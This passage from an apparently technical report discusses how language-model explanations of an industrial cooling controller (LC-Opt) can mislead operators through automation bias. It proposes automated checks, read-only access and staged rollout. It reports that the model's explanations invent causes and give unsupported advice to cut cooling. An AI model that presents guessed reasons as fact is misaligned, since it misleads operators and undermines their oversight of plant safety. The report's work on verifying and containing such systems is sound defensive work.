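People sometimes follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of this from aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis. It notes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the outcome.

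Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as advice to speed up a pump to save energy. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it. A report on step 1 that omits branch 1's small share of the coolant makes an error of omission more likely.

An explanation may expose bad reasoning, but it can also make the advice more persuasive. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. The review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the system's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

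A plant report should put the sentence "Branch 2 is one of the coldest" next to the three temperatures, so that an operator can check it at a glance. When the report states a cause, it should include the result of the counterfactual test. Without that result, checking the cause is harder than reading the log, and the explanation may do more harm than good.

Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same review. In a control room, this would take too long for every routine report, but it makes more sense for overrides. The operator could look at the readings and choose "leave", "override" or "unsure" before opening the advice.

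Time pressure may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task and setting. It also notes that less confident people tend to seek more advice. This could be a problem in plants where operators rarely intervene by hand.

Too little trust is also a problem. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes how operators accustomed to simple control loops sometimes switch off an advanced controller because they don't understand its actions. A good report could prevent this. Operators should therefore trust reports about as much as their accuracy warrants. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, also argue that workers must be able to adjust their trust in adaptive systems over time. Plant reports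 could support this by showing how often past reports of the same kind were right.

It is unclear how strongly fluent reports affect control-room operators, because most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work. Naagarajan and colleagues list automation bias as a risk of their own method and leave tests with operators to future work. Researchers could show operators the same simulated plant with no report, a correct report, or a fluent but wrong one, and measure how often they choose the right action. Comparing operators given the wrong report with those given none would show how much an undetected error can harm operators' decisions.

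### Which checks should a report pass?

The evidence an operator needs depends on what the report claims:

| Part of the report | Checks it should pass | What to show if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A program recomputes it from the log with the right sensor, unit and time; the sensor shows no sign of a fault | The logged value |
| Cause, written rule | A program runs the plant's own rules on the logged inputs and finds the same condition | The rule that applied |
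| Cause, learned policy | The policy receives the named input; changing that input changes the action | "Reason unknown" |
| Effect or saving | A simulation or adjusted baseline supports it by more than the likely error | The measured change, with no cause |
| Recommended override | Its facts pass the checks above; the setting is possible and within limits; a simulation shows that it beats the controller's action | The readings and any alarm, with no advice |

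Checks on a learned policy must use the exact version that made the decision, and should still test several values and groups of inputs, as described earlier.

These checks would have caught most of the errors that LC-Opt's expert missed. Comparing three temperatures would have caught the mistake at step 25, a list of inputs would have ruled out the unseen parameter at step 13, and a range check would have stopped the advice at step 16. At step 5, simulating the recommended pump setting would have shown whether it saved energy.

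Whether an operator should follow advice that passes the checks also depends on the consequences of a mistake. The probability that the advice is right must exceed k/(1 + k), as in the scoring rule for stated reasons, but here k is the loss from wrong advice divided by the benefit of correct advice.

If advice to reduce cooling would save $5 of electricity when right and cause $500 of damage when wrong, the operator should be more than 99% sure it is right before following it. If advice to add cooling would prevent $500 of damage when right and waste $5 of electricity when wrong, being 1% sure is enough. These figures are invented, but five of the nine scaled LC-Opt explanations contain advice, and all of it aims to reduce cooling, so it needs strong evidence.

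Alarms and operating procedures should take priority over any report. If a blade passes its temperature limit, the operator should follow the procedure for overheating, even if the report gives a convincing reason for the controller's action. Operators also shouldn't override a controller just because an explanation is missing, since a controller can act sensibly without anyone being able to explain why.

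For this to work, operators have to accept "reason unknown" as a normal answer. All eleven LC-Opt explanations include reasons, and the expert praised the guess at step 13. A plant should record how often its reports give "reason unknown" as the answer. If they almost never do, the model is probably guessing. If they do so for most unusual actions, operators get little help with the actions they most need explained.

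### Read-only access

The software that writes reports should be able to read plant data but not change any setting, as in GE Vernova's system for power plants. An error in a report can then affect the equipment only if a person acts on it. Read-only access is easy to arrange if the software works from a copy of the log.

In the larger system that Naug and colleagues propose for LC-Opt, the agent that explains actions shares a message channel with the agents that choose them and pass them to the equipment, so keeping explanation separate from control takes more care. A plant could let the explaining agent receive messages on that channel but block it from sending any that the other agents would treat as commands. An operator who accepts its advice should enter the change through the normal control system, which still applies its limits and interlocks.

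The log should record who made the change and which report they had read. Investigators could then tell an operator's own decision from one that a faulty report had prompted.

### Introducing reports in stages

In the shadow mode planned for LC-Opt, the learned controller would propose actions without carrying them out, and software would compare them with the existing system's actions. Naug and colleagues designed this stage to test the controller, but it could also test the reports before operators rely on them.

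However, shadow mode can't test every statement. Suppose the learned controller proposes coolant at 29 °C while the existing rules keep it at 27 °C. A program can check the proposed value and rerun the policy to test the stated cause. But a report that the change "reduced tower power" would be false, because the change never happened. Reports in shadow mode should describe the action as a proposal and any effect as simulated.

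The existing rule-based controller is a useful first test of a language model's reports, because it is running a real plant and a program can determine exactly why it takes each action. A language model that can't report accurately on written rules isn't ready to report on a learned policy.

A plant could then introduce reports in the following order:

1. Generate reports from old logs and measure how many errors the checks and reviewers catch.
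2. Generate reports from live data, but show them only to reviewers.
3. Give operators descriptions that a program has checked against the log.
4. Add causes that have passed their tests.
5. Add advice for a non-critical part of the plant, with the operator making each decision.

Each stage needs a target set in advance. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 reports, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. A plant could collect 300 reports in little more than a day, but they would cover similar weather and workloads, so the sample should include hot and cold days, light and heavy computing loads, and periods with faulty sensors.

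Retraining the policy, replacing the language model or changing the plant can make earlier test results out of date. After any of these changes, the reports should go back to the second stage until they pass the tests again.
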